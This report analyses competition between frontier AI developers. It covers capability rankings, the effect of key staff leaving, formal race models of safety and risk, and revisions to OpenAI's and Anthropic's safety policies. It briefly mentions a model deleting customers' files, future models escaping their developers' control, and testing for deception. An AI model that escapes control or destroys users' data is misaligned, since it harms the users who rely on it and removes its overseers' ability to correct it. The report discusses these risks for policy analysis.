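# Competition between frontier AI developers and the loss of key staff

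## Who is competing, for what, and where do individual people matter?

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The few labs that exist hire from the same small group of researchers. A researcher who leaves one may join a competitor, found a new company or stop working on such models. The effect of a departure depends on how close the competitors are and how much the work relies on particular people rather than on money and machines.

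### The competitors and what they compete for

In late 2026 the contest at the top is mainly between three American companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists four more American companies with their own models: Meta, Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia, and xAI, which makes Grok. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were already large technology companies. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that this spread leaves China with no single point of failure. By the same reasoning, China depends less than the United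 States on the staff of any one lab.

The labs compete most visibly for capability, which also helps them compete for customers and capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and credited its early focus on business customers. Some of those customers were already looking for cheaper models, and OpenAI priced its November flagship 20% below the previous one. To raise capital, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in 2026, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

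Much of that money buys computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The labs also compete for staff, the only resource that can choose to leave and take some of its value with it.

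### How close the leaders are

Single tests of AI models wear out quickly. Within one to three years the best models score near the maximum, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore merges many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and fits all of them together so that

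expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. It set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly doubling the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

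Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the index record at 174, up from 169. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says these two models top the index. Google had been further back. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its Gemini 4 Argon 166 points in October, up from 157 for the Gemini model of early September.

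Epoch AI has published dated scores for the wider field up to the start of August 2026. It has changed its scoring method since the November figures, so the ones below are not exactly comparable. For each model, the last column gives the time between its release and that of the first record-setting model to reach its score.

| Developer | Best model to early August 2026 | Released | Score | Months behind the record at release |
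|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 154.4 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 7 |
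| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 7 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 9 |

Three Chinese companies ranked above Meta and xAI in this list, though DeepSeek only narrowly, so American developers are not uniformly ahead of Chinese ones. The American lead is steadier at the very top. Epoch AI found that from 2023, in data that appear to end in December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average and never by less than four. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and cites export controls on chips among the causes. The true gap may be larger than the scores suggest. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers tune open-weight models to the benchmarks more aggressively.

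Small differences on the index deserve some caution. Epoch AI refits every score when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 at the time of Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by late October. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score, at 72%. The chance that it was more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower, was 99%.

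Other measures put the same companies in the lead but differ on the gaps between them. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the Intelligence Index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later Carbon was fourth, behind Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Neon scored 61 and Carbon 60. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

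On a harder test, the ranking looks more settled. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 19.3% of them, Fable 5.2 16.4% and the best Google model 10.9%, even though safety filters lowered the top two models' scores. These rankings all cover only models that outsiders can test, so the order may be different for the models labs keep internal.

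### Making a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with choosing which ideas to try. Researchers propose changes to the network's design, the data or the training method, and they always have more proposals than the computing budget can test at full size. Someone has to bet on a few of them without knowing whether they will work. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

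Reasoning is the bet with the most measurable result. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier on the Epoch index has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Few decisions in the field have mattered as much, but OpenAI was the only company to benefit for just a short time. Four months after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored higher, and Google held the overall record by the end of March 2025.

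Next, a team trains many small models that differ in one respect and uses the results to predict what the change would do at full scale. Running these experiments is mostly engineering, but the team needs judgement to decide which experiment would settle a question and whether a gain in a small model will hold in one a thousand times larger. Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, which people use but do not write down. AI systems may not yet replace it. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. However, those tasks came from a research institute, not a lab that trains models.

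The large training run comes next, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. In late 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said it could soon approach $1 billion. Computing power matters most at this stage. Engineers spread the work over thousands of chips, replace those that fail and restart from saved copies, and a well-organised team can do this without any one member. But the team still relies on a few people's judgement to decide which design gets the budget and what to do if the run goes wrong halfway.

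Later training turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. Staff train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever scored well (reinforcement learning). Computing power matters here too, but so does the taste of the people who pick the examples and tasks and decide what counts as a good result. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test but still called OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. They blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor fine-tuning data. They are outsiders, but if they are right, a handful of choices undid some of the gains from a great deal of computing power.

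The lab tests the model before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, the ability to improve AI systems, and deception. Software can run many such tests unattended, but people have to choose what to test for and decide whether a bad result should delay the release. Safety staff, whose main work is to find and reduce the dangers of their employer's models, may disagree on these decisions with executives under commercial pressure. Labs often release a model in stages. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October.

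Companies founded by researchers who left established labs give a rough idea of what judgement can achieve without those labs' resources. Axios argued that even the smartest approach would fail without billions of dollars in infrastructure. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, partly supports this. The year after its public launch, it had a model on the Epoch index, but that model was nine months behind the record. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, is a counterexample. It now makes the highest-scoring model, though only after years of work and very large investments from Google, Amazon and others. The founding team's skill evidently helped attract that money, so the effects of skill and money are hard to separate.

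### Forms of key-person loss

Key-person loss is the departure, dismissal, reassignment, illness or death of someone whose absence could measurably slow an organisation. The form of the loss determines where the person's knowledge goes.

When someone moves to a rival, one lab loses their skill and a direct competitor gains it. A start-up founded by former staff may also compete, but often it does something else. William Fedus left OpenAI and now leads Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and raised more than $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence. When Yann LeCun decided to leave Meta to found a company, Meta said it planned to partner with the company. Axios expected large companies to buy some of these start-ups, bringing the ideas back in-house. When someone leaves the field, their old lab still loses their skill, but no competitor gains it.

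A researcher who changes roles, for example through promotion to management, may stop running experiments, but colleagues can still ask for advice. Unlike a resignation, a dismissal is the employer's choice. The employer presumably expects to be better off, but it can misjudge. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. Deaths are unusually useful as evidence of how much individuals matter, because nobody chooses them for business reasons. People tend to resign from organisations that are already in trouble, so a slowdown after a resignation may have begun before it.

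### Three different effects

A single departure can slow the lab that loses the person, change how competing labs rank, and alter the pace of the whole field. Discussions of talent often treat these effects as one, but a departure that slows one lab could speed up the field.

Suppose that labs A and B both stand at 170 on the index and would each gain 14 points over the next year. A leading researcher then moves from A to B, and A gains 12 points while B gains 15. Lab A ends at 182, two points lower than it would have been, which is about seven weeks of normal progress. The gap between the labs changes by more, from a tie to a three-point lead for B. The best model in the world scores 185 instead of 184, so the frontier has moved slightly faster. If the researcher had retired instead and B were unaffected, A would have lost the same two points, but the frontier would still have reached 184.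 These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody can observe how the labs would have done if the researcher had stayed.

A lab that loses key staff should be compared with how it would likely have progressed had they stayed. Its score can rise even if the departures set it back, since every competitor's score is rising too. This makes the 2026 departures from Google DeepMind hard to judge. Rank is no better as a guide, because it can fall when newer models arrive, even if a model's score improves. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from first to fourth in three weeks this way, while its score rose by a point.

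The pace of the field matters most for safety because it determines how long everyone has to prepare for more capable systems. How much a departure affects that pace depends on whether other people would soon have had the same idea as the person who left. The history of reasoning models shows how fast rivals could follow once OpenAI had demonstrated the method, but not how long they would have taken to find it themselves.

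## In theory, does a closer race lead developers to take more risk?

When a researcher moves from one lab to another, the gap between the two labs changes, and that may affect how careful both are. A lab that is far ahead can spend months on testing and still finish first, but a lab with a rival close behind may feel that it cannot. Economists and political scientists have formally modeled what self-interested competitors would do under stated assumptions. These models are not evidence of what labs do, and their results differ on whether a closer race is more dangerous.

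### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Researchers have extended or disputed it in many later models. Each team has a capability c, which determines how fast it could work without precautions, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

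A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival's safe win. With e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and with e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if

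s − Δ > (1 − e)s, that is, if s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e before the follower has a reason to overtake. It chooses this level because taking more precautions would let a less careful team win, and taking fewer would add needless risk. The probability of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e. If the lead is larger than e, the leader takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

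Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but argue for it in only one sentence. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the follower's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e, or Δ below the leader's. The follower is as careful as it can be while still drawing level with the leader.

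In this model, a closer race is always more dangerous, and if two teams are tied, they take no precautions and disaster is certain. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public AI systems were roughly level in November 2026, yet labs still test their systems before release, so the model must leave out something important. Its predictions are also hard to check because it measures capability in units of safety. A lead of 0.6 means the leader could take 60% of full precautions and still draw level with a follower that takes none. Nobody knows how to convert a lead in months, or in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, into that unit.

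The result depends heavily on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, and that a disaster is no worse for the team that causes it than for the others. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to what its rivals do.

### A departure inside the model

This example, invented for this report, applies the formula to staff moves. Two labs have an enmity of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. One researcher adds 0.1 to the capability of whichever lab employs them.

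| What the researcher does | New lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0.6 | 40% |
| Moves from the leader to the rival | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leaves the leader and the field | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leaves the rival and the field | 0.7 | 30% |
| Moves from the rival to the leader | 0.8 | 20% |

When a researcher moves from one of the two labs to the other, the lead changes by twice the researcher's contribution, because one lab loses it and the other gains it. The same researcher can raise or lower the risk by 20 points, depending only on the direction of the move.

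In a very close race the effect can reverse. If the lead is only 0.05 and the same researcher moves from the leader to the rival, the rival goes ahead by 0.15, and the risk falls from 95% to 85%. A move from leader to rival raises the risk only if the person is worth less than the lead. With the top labs as close as they were in late 2026, a single important departure could plausibly raise or lower the risk.

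Lower enmity reduces the risk but makes it more sensitive to the size of the lead. With e = 0.8, the risk in the example starts at 25%, and the researcher's move to the rival doubles it to 50%.

Safety staff have no obvious place in the model, since c measures only capability. One way to include them is to let them change how much speed a lab gives up for each unit of safety. Suppose the leader loses some of its safety staff and must now give up 1.25 units of speed for each unit of safety. With e = 1 and the same lead of 0.6, its safety falls to 0.6/1.25 = 0.48, and the risk rises from 40% to 52%, although neither lab's capability has changed.

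### Sales, liability and the size of the prize

One objection is that safety can help a company sell its products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it pays for. Frontier labs are often the providers, so the objection is weaker for them than for their business customers.

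Competition gives developers less reason to prevent catastrophes than to prevent other accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. But it argues that frontier companies neglect research into catastrophic risks that have not yet appeared. Customers can punish a lab for a model that deletes their files, but they have little way to judge whether a future model might escape its developers' control, and they could not switch suppliers after a catastrophe.

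Customers can also discourage developers from skimping on safety before any disaster happens. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which teams share a fixed market benefit each round in proportion to their speed. Unsafe teams move faster, but they earn nothing if customers find out and refuse their products. The more likely customers are to find out, the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

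Liability changes the payoffs more directly. Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, including the team that caused it. Suppose, in the invented example, that a lab whose own AI causes the disaster must also pay damages worth a quarter of the prize. Overtaking becomes less attractive to the follower, which could win only by running a large risk of having to pay. The leader can then raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.8, which halves the risk to 20%. This works only if the lab expects to pay. No lab can pay more than it owns, and the worst disasters might leave no court to enforce payment.

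Sharing the prize would have a similar effect by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to agreements in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If such a promise lowered e from 1 to 0.75, the leader's safety in the example would again rise to 0.8. Staff who own shares in a rival, or who trust the people there, might also mind its success less.

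### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams skimp more on safety when they know how capable their rivals are. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is high, teams tend to differ widely in capability, so skimping on safety has less effect on who wins.

If no team knows even its own capability, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

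The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because no team can tell when cutting corners would help it. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk, but this is dangerous only if a weak team wins, which requires all the teams to be weak. If every team's capability is public, the danger arises when the top two are close, which happens more often. At low enmity, however, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. With e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 and two teams, it is 82% in the first case and 73% in the second.

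Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the warning about public information depends on how much luck is involved. In their model two states race for a powerful technology, and a higher score makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With m = 1, a state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time, and with m = 10 it wins more than 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the precipice*.

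More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety raises the chance of winning more. When information is public, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. Luck makes this cutback smaller, since even a reckless state cannot be sure of winning. Public information is therefore safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer once decisiveness (m) exceeds 6.

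The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of these missiles and the United States had 40. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because the researchers chose it to illustrate their results.

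Being ahead in frontier AI has not looked very decisive so far, since rivals soon caught up after OpenAI took an early lead in reasoning models. A small lead might become decisive if recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, made the lead grow on its own. The danger of a close race therefore depends partly on whether recursive self-improvement would have this effect, which is an open technical question.

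Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears all of the delay from its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. This version fits frontier AI better, since the lab in second place also trains and runs powerful models.

### More competitors

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team always raises the risk when capabilities are public. With e = 1 and μ = 1, a third team raises it from 67% to 75%. So staff who leave to found a new frontier lab can make the race more dangerous even if the gaps between the existing labs don't change. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding a team can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

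Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

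Giving every company more resources always speeds up progress. It also makes disaster less likely if the number of companies is below the same threshold, and more likely if it is above. If skilled staff count as a resource, training more researchers could make a race between two labs safer but a race between ten more dangerous.

### Laggards who gamble

In the models so far, danger comes mostly from competitors who are nearly level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a competitor who is some way behind can be more dangerous. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a risky technology over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build is riskier to deploy than a weaker version it understands better.

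A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up, and one that does not much mind losing stays out unless it catches up. In both cases a closer race is riskier. But a laggard that strongly minds losing and has fairly effective technology will gamble on deploying too early. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely, so a closer race would be less dangerous. If this applies to AI, a lab some months behind with a model good enough to win would be a greater worry than two labs level at the top. A researcher who joined the lagging lab might even reduce the risk by helping it catch up.

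Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, if deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states hold back while one is behind. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back. Below 17%, both deploy at full power at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore tempt both into racing and raise the overall risk, though further improvements would lower it again. The problem is smaller at high enmity, because states that already deploy their most dangerous technology can only benefit from making it safer.

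An experiment with people gives limited support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

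The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups made unsafe choices about equally often. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 players, players made unsafe choices more often after their opponent had made one, and when they were behind. The result for being behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the result may not apply to disasters that affect everyone.

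### Slowing down together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, see responsible development as a collective action problem. Companies may all prefer a more careful race, but each has a reason to rush if the others might. Askell and colleagues argue that such problems are often solvable and name five factors that help. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more when they all cooperate, and lose less if they cooperate but others don't. It also helps if a company gains little by rushing while its rivals cooperate, and if a race would be bad for everyone.

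Recent models make this argument more precise by letting companies react to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each advance until they decide to stop for good. If the danger is low compared with the profits, each keeps going whatever the other does. If the danger is high, each wants to stop as long as the other stops too. In that case, if each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, or if each suspects that its rival will never stop, they may race until disaster strikes.

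In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists let companies slow down, pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capability passes it. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The danger of racing, summarised as a single disaster rate λ, then determines what can last:

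- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing down, and they race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, a leader earns 0.340 if it slows down for a while against a rival that never does, and 0.345 if it races. This small difference is enough to sustain a race that neither company wants.

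Pacing can make a close race safer in this model, which reverses the original lesson. If safety knowledge is not too far behind, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety knowledge does. Neither gains by breaking away, because the rival would respond and both would face the added danger. A large lead, which is safest in *Racing to the precipice*, could make this pacing less likely, because a leader has less reason to wait for a rival that is far behind.

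In the earlier model, a team uses what it knows once, to judge how much safety it must give up to win, whereas here each company keeps checking whether its rival has held back. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if a company can hide a powerful model until deployment, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Whether openness is dangerous or helpful therefore depends largely on whether competitors can respond to what they learn.

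Two models of races between countries reach different conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence. Its measure of the winner's advantage works much like enmity, so a country that would lose little by coming second has less reason to risk disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because competitors who see coming second as a threat to their existence give too little weight to the benefits of waiting. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard stays out of one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

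The models also differ on whether one lab can make the race safer by slowing down alone. It cannot in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows loses to a less careful rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower can lead rivals to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines the question using illustrative numbers. In Gan's model, three equal labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research while AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

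In Gan's model, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall by 18 percentage points to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common limit. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The risk levels are therefore not forecasts. If the starting risk were 25%, a common limit would cut it to about 4%.

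Gan also finds a milder version of the problem when labs do more safety research. If every lab raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%, so the faster race cancels only part of the benefit.

If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. None could get ahead, and any lab's research would increase the danger from their shared frontier. This result depends on complete and immediate publication. Any delay would restore some of a lab's head start, and private research would give it a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Researchers who take what they know to a competitor also shorten head starts, but they spread findings later and less evenly than publication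 would.

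## What has competition done so far to developers' pace and safety commitments?

In several of the race models, a lab with a close rival takes fewer precautions than one with a long lead. The most direct evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from the labs' frontier safety policies, the published rules on the tests and safeguards required before a lab trains or releases a more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs to take rivals' actions into account. It is harder to establish whether competition has also shortened testing. In 2026, both companies paused some training despite competing closely.

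### Rivals in the safety policies

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to apply stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. If its models improved faster than it could prepare those safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version of this kind, still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This promise did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could always amend the policy, and it had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

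OpenAI added a clause about rivals when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its safety requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

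The clause makes sense if a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is available. But if each lab justifies weaker safeguards by pointing to the last lab's release, standards could fall gradually, with no single step adding much risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. Outsiders should at least learn if OpenAI uses the clause, because it promised to acknowledge any adjustment. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal duties, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

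Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its old promise with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

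Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, and two of these promises concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
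| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, with no promised delay |
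| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or unclear | No specific promise |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list. It covers the situation that the other three rows leave out, where the race models predict the most danger. In an April 2026 amendment, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Because OpenAI was so close behind in November 2026, the first promise probably would not have applied then.

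That first promise resembles the leader's best strategy in *Racing to the precipice*, which is to use its lead for safety without giving up the win. The resemblance doesn't independently confirm the model, because people at the labs know the theory. For example, Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was lead author on *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The resemblance shows that Anthropic reasons about rivals much as the model assumes, but not that the model correctly predicts how much risk follows.

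### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, and competition did not cause all of them. One was that tests could not show whether a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous.

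Another reason was that American politics had turned against regulation, so the government was unlikely to hold other labs to the same standard. Anthropic also feared that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND expects that meeting it would require help from national security agencies.

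A company without rivals would have faced the same unclear tests and unattainable security standard, but it could have kept its promise and waited, losing some revenue. Competition therefore best explains why Anthropic gave up the promise instead of accepting a possible delay. However, Anthropic was responding to a problem it expected. It writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab stops and less careful ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

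Pressure from investors may also have contributed to the change. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors on that scale want growth whether or not a company has rivals.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's earlier policy as a commitment to pause. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had weakened its commitments because of competition, an account Mowshowitz thinks leaves out a lot but is not wrong.

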